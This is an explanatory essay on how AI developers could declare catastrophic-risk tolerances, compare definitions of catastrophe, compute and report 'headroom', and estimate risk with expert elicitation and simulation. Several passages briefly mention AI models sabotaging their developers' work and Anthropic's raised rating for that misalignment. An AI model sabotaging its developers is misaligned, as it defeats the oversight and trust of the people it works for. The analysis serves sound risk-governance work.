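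None of these ways of choosing a level transfers easily to AI. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while many victims of an AI catastrophe might never have used the model involved. AI also has no obvious equivalent of coal. Koessler and colleagues think that AI may instead need a systematic comparison of costs and benefits, which few regulators have attempted. Shipping regulators came close when they used company revenues to calculate the economic benefit aviation produced for each death, then applied that ratio to ships. A developer's revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because it might leave out most of the value of a scientific discovery.

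Regulators have also set very different limits. For events that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. For the transport of dangerous substances, British safety authorities considered 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. For tunnels and fixed installations, Swiss environmental authorities considered 1 in a billion unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion acceptable, which is 100,000 times stricter. Part of the gap may come from what each limit covers, since a country's whole trade in dangerous goods involves more activity than one tunnel. Even so, an AI developer that wanted to appear cautious could cite a regulatory precedent for a tolerance anywhere in this wide range.

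### Definitions of catastrophe that don't match

Even a single AI company can define the harm in different ways. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including those of California's SB 53, and used figures close to the law's. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, has a much higher threshold. When OpenAI published the governance framework in May 2026, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. For comparison, the table also includes the British government's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it.

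| Source | Harm to people | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths in a single incident | $1 billion in a single incident |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic | No number: existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | No number |
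| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |

A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 and in the British register, but it would fall below the threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's policy is ambiguous about whether it would qualify.

The same differences would make tolerances impossible to compare. Suppose three companies each declare a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and pose identical risks. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of contributing to an event that kills more than 50 people, and events with ten times as many deaths are a tenth as likely.

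| Company's definition of catastrophe | Estimated chance per year | Result against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | Ten times over the limit |
| More than 1,000 deaths | 1 in 20,000 | Headroom of a factor of two |
| More than 5,000 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | Headroom of a factor of ten |

The company with the strictest definition would look reckless and the one with the loosest would look careful.

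Anthropic's definition would not allow the calculation. Its policy describes some harms more specifically. For novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, it refers to events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. For AI systems that sabotage their developers' work, it describes the harm as "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". That harm is a change in probability rather than an event, so nobody could count how often it had happened. A tolerance for it would limit the chance that the odds of a later catastrophe rise substantially, and Anthropic would have to say how large a rise counts as substantial.

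Anthropic is not unusual in using words instead of numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer for referring only to "severe harm" without defining it. A developer can also have reasonable motives for setting a high or flexible threshold. OpenAI says it chose its high figure so that the most severe risks would receive enough attention. But a company could keep its own definition for internal priorities and still report its tolerance at several fixed levels of harm, such as 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. Readers could then compare companies at each level, however each company defines a catastrophe.

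### Who should choose the level

Most of these writers think companies should not have the final say on the tolerance. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through a democratic process, and Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to set it. In the four industries Behrens and Özcan examined (nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation), government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet the standard. The strongest reason not to leave the decision to AI developers is that they receive the revenue from their models while other people bear most of the risk. Even the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, accepts that the final decision requires public debate and suitable governance.

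The disagreement is mainly about what to do until a regulator acts. Campos and colleagues want developers to declare a tolerance now, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. Anderson-Samways and colleagues want a government agency or an industry body to write a standard tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels of people with different interests in the outcome.

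Anthropic recommends that third parties, eventually under national regulation, judge whether each developer has adequately argued that its systems are safe. It doesn't propose a numerical limit, because it thinks nobody can yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be needed. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

A number wouldn't remove that difference, but it would make it harder for a company to deceive itself about whether its risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find their risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, and that choosing a limit in advance prevents this. They also acknowledge that a fixed limit gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

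Anthropic is also concerned about competition. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may become less safe. This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to stop, but a much weaker one against declaring a tolerance, since a company could publish its tolerance, report that it had exceeded it, and explain why it was continuing.

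Few people have proposed numbers. Campos and colleagues use 1 per cent and 10 per cent only as illustrations. Drawing on other industries, Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively offer a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year for events that kill at least 1,000 people. They suggest that Anthropic set the threshold for its then-highest safety level within this range, and the threshold for the level below it about a hundred times lower. These figures apply to the risk before safeguards and are meant for deciding which safeguards a model needs, so a company couldn't adopt them unchanged as a tolerance for the risk that remains afterwards. The range also spans a factor of a million, which leaves most of the decision open.

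Surveys might narrow the choice of tolerance. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians, in which 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living twenty years longer. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

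The answers suggest that many people want the risk to be much lower than in the forecasts Noetel cites, which give a 2 to 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Even a 2 per cent chance, spread equally over 75 years, is about 1 in 3,700 a year, nearly three times the most lenient limit in Anderson-Samways and colleagues' range.

But the survey doesn't supply a tolerance, because people who would wait ten years to reach 0.5 per cent haven't said that 0.5 per cent is low enough. The "4,000 times" in Noetel's title is also hard to use, because he compares a risk of death per flight with forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 without showing how he converts them to a common measure. A more useful survey would ask people about a tolerance that specifies the harm, period and unit, and would tell them what they would give up for the precautions.

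Until a regulator chooses a level, a developer could use the figures in SB 53 as one of its reporting sizes. It would then choose the probability for that size but not the definition of catastrophe. If other developers reported against the same event, a regulator that later wanted to impose a limit could compare their declared tolerances.

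## How headroom is calculated

Let T be the declared tolerance and R the risk estimate, both expressed as the yearly probability of the same event. A company can state the distance between them as the difference (T − R), the ratio (T/R), the share of the tolerance used (R/T), or the base-10 logarithm of T/R, which gives the distance in powers of ten.

The company in the opening example had a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, and its estimate rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 in six months.

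| | First report | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, T − R | 9 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Ratio, T/R | 10 | 2 |
| Logarithm, log₁₀(T/R) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Share used, R/T | 10% | 50% |

The risk became five times larger. The difference fell by only 44 per cent, while the ratio fell from 10 to 2.

### When each form misleads

The difference between the limit and the estimated risk hides growth in a risk that is still far below the limit. If the estimate rose tenfold from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the difference would shrink by only 9 per cent. The difference is more useful when a company wants to know whether a particular addition would keep it within its limit. If the difference is 5 in 100,000, a new product that adds 2 in 100,000 would fit. Banks state their headroom as a difference because a loss directly reduces their capital. According to the Bank of England's *Financial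 Stability in Focus*, British banks together hold more capital than regulators require, and the excess is worth about 2 per cent of their risk-weighted assets.

The ratio shows growth clearly but not how dangerous the company is. A company with a tolerance of 1 in 100 and an estimate of 1 in 1,000 has a ratio of 10, the same ratio as the company in the first report, but poses a hundred times the risk. The ratio also exaggerates improvements in tiny estimates. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, cutting an estimate from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion raises the ratio from 10,000 to 100,000, although the reduction is less than a ten-thousandth of the tolerance.

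On the logarithmic scale, zero means the company is exactly at its limit. Equal steps represent equal proportional changes, which makes it easy to add up the effects of different causes. But few readers would guess that a fall from 0.3 to 0 means the risk has doubled.

The share used is the best form for adding up different routes to the same harm. Suppose biological weapons use 15 per cent of the tolerance, cyberattacks 10 per cent and loss of control 25 per cent. Together they use about 50 per cent. The corresponding ratios are 6.7, 10 and 4, which all look more comfortable than the combined ratio of 2. However, readers may take "50 per cent used" to mean that the other half is there to be used. Campos and colleagues describe a tolerance as a budget that developers may "spend" up to the limit.

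The ratio seems the best headline figure, provided the company always prints T and R beside it. In the rest of this section, "headroom" means the ratio unless stated otherwise.

### Over several years and several developers

A yearly headroom figure doesn't show how risk accumulates. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is p and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n × p when n × p is small. A company whose risk stays at a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 for ten years therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. To keep the risk over the whole decade to 1 in 10,000, it would need a yearly limit of about 1 in 100,000.

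The same formula can combine the risks from several developers. If five companies each pose an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk is about 5 in 10,000. But the risks may not be independent. If all five models shared a flaw and would fail together or not at all, the chance of any catastrophe would be only 1 in 10,000, though it might be a worse one. The combined chance can't exceed the sum of the five, as long as each estimate already reflects how the companies affect one another, for example by pressuring one another to release models sooner.

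Adding the estimates also requires a common definition of the event and a common baseline, and developers currently have neither.

Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. If a regulator set that total at 1 in 10,000 a year, someone would have to divide it among developers. Five developers with equal shares would each be allowed 1 in 50,000. The company in the example, with an estimate of 1 in 20,000, would have a headroom of 2 against its own tolerance, but its estimate would be two and a half times its share.

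Equal shares are simple, but the arrival of a sixth developer would reduce each share to 1 in 60,000, and the other five would lose a sixth of their headroom without having done anything differently. Shares proportional to revenue would allow the largest companies to create the most risk, which is defensible only if their models also bring most of the benefit. Under either rule, the regulator would have to hold back part of the total for newcomers and for developers outside its jurisdiction.

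A figure for the whole industry can also hide a company that exceeds its share of the limit. Suppose four of the five companies have estimates of 1 in 100,000 and the fifth has an estimate of 6 in 100,000. The industry is exactly at its limit of 1 in 10,000, but the fifth company is at three times its share, while the others have each used half of theirs. The Bank of England has similarly observed that banks' headroom varies considerably from one bank to another and over time.

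Until someone divides an industry-wide risk limit among developers, a developer can at least make clear that its own small contribution is not the whole risk. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds relatively little to the risk other developers already create.

### Headroom for each size of harm

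A company that declares a frequency-severity curve, with lower limits for larger harms, has a separate headroom for each size of harm. Suppose it accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for events with at least 100 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for events with at least 10,000 deaths. If it estimates these chances at 2 in 10,000 and 8 in a million, its headroom is 5 for the smaller events and 1.25 for the larger ones.

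The company should report the smaller headroom, 1.25, as its headline figure, because it exceeds its tolerance if its risk crosses the curve at any point. The average of the two headrooms, about 3, would not match either risk. The headline should also state the size of harm at which headroom is smallest, since this may change in the next report.

Estimates at two points on the curve may not be enough to tell whether the company meets its limits between them. For example, the same curve might allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Based on the two estimates, the chance of such an event must be between 8 in a million and 2 in 10,000, because every event with at least 10,000 deaths also has at least 1,000, and every event with at least 1,000 also has at least 100. It could be 1.5 in 10,000, which is over the limit, so the company also needs an estimate for events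 with at least 1,000 deaths.

### Why headroom changed

Headroom can shrink because the company lowered its tolerance or because its estimate rose. Logarithms separate the two causes exactly:

Δlog(T/R) = Δlog T − Δlog R

Here Δ means the change since the last report. In the opening example, the tolerance stayed the same and the estimate rose fivefold, so the change is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. If the company had also raised its tolerance tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the change would be 1.0 − 0.7 = +0.3. Its headroom would have doubled from 10 to 20 even though the risk became five times larger.

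The estimate can also rise, either because the risk has grown or because the company has discovered that it was higher than it had thought. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous content. It then retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The discovery did not increase the risk, because the gap had already existed for months, but it showed that the earlier rating had been too favorable.

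To separate the two reasons, a company can restate its previous estimate. Let R₀ be the estimate it published last time, R₀′ its present view of the risk on that earlier date, and R₁ its estimate today. Then:

Δlog R = (log R₁ − log R₀′) + (log R₀′ − log R₀)

The first bracket is the change in the risk itself, and the second is the change in what the company knows about it. Suppose the company whose estimate rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 now believes that the first figure should have been 1 in 40,000. Correcting that figure multiplies the estimate by 2.5, and the risk itself then doubled. The first report should have given a headroom of 4 instead of 10.

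The company can divide changed risk further, for example into the effects of new models and new safeguards. The size of each effect can depend on which one the company calculates first, because a filter may block a different share of dangerous requests on a new model than on an old one. The company should therefore always calculate the effects in the same order.

A company may be tempted to attribute a fall in headroom to changed knowledge, since measuring risk more carefully sounds better than becoming more dangerous. Publishing the restated figure makes this harder, because the company must then admit how wrong its last report was.

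Verbal ratings don't allow such a calculation. The same blog post reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access might sabotage its developer's work, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic can explain the reasons in prose, but nobody can calculate how much of the increase each reason accounts for.

Existing rules require much of the information needed to calculate headroom. Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report and what they imply for the overall risk. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires each updated report to include a log of how and why the report changed.

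### Warning bands

Headrooms of 1.25 and 25 are both within the limit, but they should lead to different decisions. A company can set warning bands and decide in advance what it will do in each. The levels below are invented. Most of the actions come from Koessler and colleagues, who suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run deeper evaluations with outside experts.

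| Headroom | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Reports on the normal schedule |
| From 3 to just under 10 | Tells the board and re-estimates the risk every month |
| From 1 to just under 3 | Starts no larger training run and widens no release until outside evaluators have checked the estimate and the board has agreed |
| Below 1 | Tells the regulator and the public at once, and suspends the activities that took it over the limit |

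The actions have to become stricter gradually as headroom falls. If the company had to suspend its work as soon as headroom fell below 3, its real tolerance would be a third of the declared one, and it would need another set of warnings at headroom levels above 3.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting thresholds at about the level of "substantial" risk, to leave some margin before the risk becomes "severe". The margin should be wide enough to last until the next recalibration, even as models become cheaper, more accessible and more expert. Under the AI Office's code, a developer that can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable must also take measures to keep it acceptable before proceeding. These can include restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

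Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. A warning band would require the same approval whenever the risk came close to the limit, whatever argument the company used.

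### When the risk grows between reports

Fast-growing risk is hard to track with a measure that a company publishes only a few times a year. If the current risk R doubles every d months, the headroom below the tolerance T lasts d × log₂(T/R) months.

| Headroom today | Risk doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 19 months | 6 months | 3 months |
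| 2 | 12 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1.25 | 4 months | 5–6 weeks | 3 weeks |

If a company reports a headroom of 2 and its risk doubles every four months, it would cross its limit after four months. If it reports every six months, its next report would come two months after that and show a headroom of about 0.7. To stay within the limit for the full six months, it would have to start with a headroom of at least 2.8, which is why the third warning band above begins just under 3. A company whose risk grew faster would need wider bands or more frequent reports.

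The delay before publication further reduces the time available. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report describes the company's position on a date up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report described the position on 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5.

Growth also affects what R means. Suppose the company calculates a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 by assuming that its present models will run unchanged for a year. If the risk doubles every four months instead, the chance of a catastrophe over that year is about 3.4 times higher, or 1 in 6,000. The company would report a headroom of 2 even though its risk over the year would exceed its tolerance. It should therefore publish two estimates, one for its present models and one that includes the models it plans to use. Developers must already provide part of the second under the AI Office's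 code, which requires them to describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how later models may differ.

A smooth growth rate is a simplification, because a new model can multiply the risk on the day employees start using it, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Anthropic revealed in its August Risk Report that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A fixed schedule, however frequent, cannot guarantee a warning before such a jump.

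Reports triggered by growth deal with jumps better. A forum discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, describes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under which the company would carry out a comprehensive assessment after six months or after a more than fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods). Campos and colleagues likewise want developers to schedule evaluations by both effective compute and time. Anthropic's current policy requires an extra analysis when the company releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, the company has 30 days to produce the analysis after concluding that the model poses significantly more risk. The new trigger is more closely tied to risk than effective compute is, but it depends more on the company's own judgement,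 and 30 days is a long time for a company with a headroom of 1.25.

The safest rule is to estimate headroom before a jump in capabilities. Campos and colleagues point out that developers can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, to predict which danger thresholds a new model will probably cross. A company could forecast its headroom before each large training run and, if the forecast fell into a lower band, prepare the safeguards before training starts. It would still have to test the model during training, since the forecast might be wrong. Without a forecast, a published headroom figure describes a past position and gives little protection when models improve quickly.

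### A one-page report

A hypothetical company that reports every six months could fit these figures on one page. It counts any single event that its models materially contribute to, including events that happen after the models are stolen.

| Item | Position on 30 June |
|---|---|
| Lowest headroom | 1.25, for events with at least 10,000 deaths |
| Lowest headroom since the last report | 0.6, for three weeks in May |
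| Warning band | From 1 to just under 3: larger training runs and wider releases are on hold |
| Forecast for 31 December | 2.5 if a second filter works as planned; 0.6 if the company released its next model without it |
| What would invalidate the estimate | Theft of a model, or a reliable way around the filter |

| Deaths in one event | Tolerance per year | Estimate per year | Headroom | Headroom in last report |
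|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 5 | 25 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 125,000 | 1.25 | 6.25 |

The third table explains the fall from 6.25 to 1.25 for the largest events.

| Cause | Change in log₁₀(T/R) | Headroom after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance: unchanged | 0 | 6.25 |
| Changed knowledge: the filter had been missing some requests since last year | −0.4 | 2.5 |
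| Changed risk: more capable models | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Changed risk: repaired filter | +0.3 | 1.25 |
| Total | −0.7 | |

The company's December report gave a headroom of 6.25, which required only monthly estimates. The restated figure is 2.5, so the company should already have put larger training runs on hold. In May it began using the new models three weeks before it repaired the filter, and it was over its limit during those weeks. If the page gave only the position on 30 June, nobody outside the company would learn of either mistake.

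## How the risk would be estimated

An AI developer can't estimate its catastrophic risk by counting past AI catastrophes, because it has none to count. Nuclear engineers once had a similar problem with reactor accidents. In the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, they broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes this as the first large-scale use of such methods on a complex engineered system.

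An AI developer could estimate its risk in much the same way. It would define the harmful event, list the scenarios that could lead to it and break each scenario into factors. It would then find evidence for each factor, combine the factors into a yearly probability and subtract the effect of its safeguards.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer declares that its models will add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a single event that kills more than 1,000 people. In one scenario, a group misuses a model to help with an attack. The figures are illustrative. There are five attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe without the model and a 4 in 100,000 chance with the model's unrestricted help. The developer's safeguards remove 90 per cent of the added chance.

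| | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 5 × 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| With the model, no safeguards | 5 × 4 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 |
| Added by the model | 20 − 5 | 15 in 100,000 |
| Added after safeguards | 15 × 0.1 | 1.5 in 100,000 |

Without safeguards, the added risk is one and a half times the tolerance. With safeguards that remove 90 per cent of the added chance, the headroom is 6.7 for this scenario. If they removed 99 per cent, the share of the risk that gets through would fall from a tenth to a hundredth, so the added risk would fall tenfold to 1.5 in a million and the headroom would rise to 67.

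The developer has to be careful about what its percentage measures. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a test, someone who rewords a request 100 times still has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one version through, assuming each version has an independent 1 per cent chance.

Theft can also matter more than the quality of the filter. Suppose the safeguards remove 99 per cent of the added risk, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the attackers get a stolen copy of the model without safeguards. About 6 per cent of the added risk remains, and the headroom falls from 67 to 11. Even a perfect filter would raise it only to 13.

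### Listing the scenarios

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed a detailed version of this procedure and applied it to cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build each scenario from a type of attacker, target and method of attack. Their categories give 560 combinations, from which they drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. They then choose scenarios from the rest, including some that resemble past attacks and some in which AI could make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often or make a new kind of attack possible.

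Adding up a handful of scenarios can't give the total risk, because most of the possibilities are missing. Murray and colleagues would work out how each scenario relates to the broader category it represents, then convert the overall tolerance into a limit for that scenario. They acknowledge that their selection favours familiar kinds of attack, but think this may be justified when looking only 12 months ahead. That seems reasonable for ordinary cybercrime but less convincing for catastrophes, where an unprecedented attack could account for much of the risk.

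*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead of from past attacks. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, and ask how each could lead to harm, including through incompetence. They trace possible consequences forwards from the system and work backwards from the harm to whatever would make it possible.

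This approach is less likely to miss an unfamiliar danger, but Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Either method would improve on common practice, because Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Breaking a scenario into factors

For misuse, SaferAI's method uses four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The first two are separate because AI can affect them differently. A model that makes an attack look easier may attract new attackers, while one that saves time may let existing ones try more often.

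In the invented example, the model affected only the chance of success. If it also raised the number of attempts from five to eight, the added risk before safeguards would be 27 in 100,000 instead of 15. With safeguards that are 90 per cent effective, the headroom would fall from 6.7 to 3.7. A developer that tests only how much its model helps one attacker would miss this increase in risk.

A developer has to adjust the damage factor before using the method to calculate headroom. SaferAI's cyber models estimate expected damage in dollars per year, which can be the same for many small thefts and one rare catastrophe. A developer whose tolerance refers to one large event has to estimate how likely a successful attack is to reach that size.

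The probability of success usually needs a further breakdown. If an attacker has to complete several steps, the developer multiplies their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The 1 in 100,000 chance in the example might consist of two steps with a 1 in 100 chance each and a final 1 in 10 chance that the harm is large enough. If the model raises the chance of just one step from 1 to 4 per cent, it makes the whole attack four times more likely to succeed. If the attacker has alternative routes and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

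P(success) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Two routes with chances of 30 and 20 per cent therefore give 44 per cent, not 50.

Splitting a scenario into smaller steps makes it easier to compare each step with a test of the model, and shows where a safeguard would do the most good. But Murray and colleagues warn against splitting a scenario too finely. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers can get into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks. If researchers divide that question into narrow technical steps, they will leave out some routes into the network. Each expert may also picture a different attack, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that someone would carry out.

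The factors can also affect one another. For example, more people may attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed. SaferAI's models leave out this connection to keep the calculation manageable. If the chance of success doubled and the number of attempts doubled in response, the risk would quadruple, but a model that held the number of attempts constant would show it only doubling.

### Finding evidence for each factor

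SaferAI first estimates the risk without AI, using records of past attacks, case studies and reviews by specialists. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

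Historical records are much less useful for catastrophes. Fifty years without a particular kind of disaster are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly chance of almost 6 per cent, so they can't show that the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

The next step is to estimate how much the AI model changes each factor. Researchers could run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. They could also ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from the model, or study incidents in which attackers used AI. SaferAI mainly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and can be repeated on every new model. Someone still has to judge what a benchmark score means for a real attack, because the score isn't a probability of harm.

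*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts could make that judgement. It considered a single step, in which a criminal group attacking a large American company creates and installs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step without AI at 25 per cent. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five hacking-competition problems from Cybench, which the fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each problem, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest problem its AI model could solve.

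The experts had 15 minutes per task to estimate alone, discuss their answers and revise them. They put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models then available and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench problems. The sample was very small, with seven people answering every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what was asked. Some participants also felt pulled to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

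The researchers had divided the experts into two groups, and the most useful result is that the groups disagreed. On the fourth task, the final estimates were 55 to 60 per cent in one group and 33 per cent in the other. The first group's increase over the 25 per cent baseline was about four times as large. Its members thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other group thought that competition problems are too tidy to predict success in a real attack, which involves many connected problems at once. Murray and colleagues point out that more problems of the same kind wouldn't settle this disagreement, and they recommend uplift studies, which measure something closer to the real task.

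### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Even that could require 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons, and took weeks or months.

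The researchers therefore also used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asked it for estimates from each point of view. It provided estimates for all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. The estimates were higher still for a future AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the averages, so the apparent reduction may be mostly a result of the estimation method.

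The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiplied through the risk model, so the human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times larger. A developer could make its headroom look about ten times better by replacing human experts with simulated ones. It would have an additional conflict of interest if it used its own AI model to estimate the risk from that model.

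Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that other experts could say which ones they disagreed with. That is a good reason to publish a rough estimate, but it would not justify approving a model on the grounds that its estimated risk falls just below a limit.

### Estimates for biological risk

Some researchers have asked experts directly about the final harm instead of building it up from many factors. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs structured forecasting studies, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. It asked about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist gave these yearly probabilities:

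| Condition | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| The same AI, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Like the invented example, the study has a baseline risk, an increase from AI and a reduction from safeguards. AI adds about 1.2 percentage points without the safeguards and 0.1 with them, so the safeguards remove roughly 92 per cent of the added risk. These figures are approximate, because subtracting one median from another doesn't necessarily give the median expert's estimate of the difference.

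An AI developer couldn't use the figures directly to report its own headroom, because they cover all AI models rather than one company's share, and a developer doesn't control the screening of DNA orders. But the remaining 0.1 percentage points amount to 1 in 1,000 a year, so if a regulator allowed the whole industry to add 1 in 10,000, the industry would be at ten times the limit even with both precautions in place.

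Asking experts about the final harm takes much less work than having them estimate dozens of factors, but it reveals less about why they disagree. Conditional questions can partly make up for this. Righetti and Halstead, whose work Murray and colleagues cite, start from a hypothetical result, such as AI raising by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a dangerous pathogen, and estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. If a laboratory study later measured the increase, a developer would already have a rough idea of what the result implied.

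### Combining the estimates

SaferAI asks each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A computer turns these answers into a range of possible values for each factor. It then repeatedly picks a value from every range and calculates the total risk, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The results form a range for the total risk.

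The method is particularly weak for catastrophes. According to Murray and colleagues, its ranges describe how unsure experts are about the average, not how widely real outcomes could vary. The method probably underestimates total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it, so they recommend modelling extreme events separately. A developer whose tolerance covers only events with more than 1,000 deaths would need a separate model for nearly everything it reports.

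Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, such as one covering a factor of ten, and avoid precise probabilities where there is little historical evidence. The assessors also record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating, and a workbook combines the ratings into a report card. If a developer's tolerance was 1 in 10,000 and its estimate lay between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, it could report a headroom of 10 to 100. Reporting a range is more honest than giving an exact figure that nobody can justify. But the risk could grow several-fold without leaving its band, so the developer would also have to report changes within the band.

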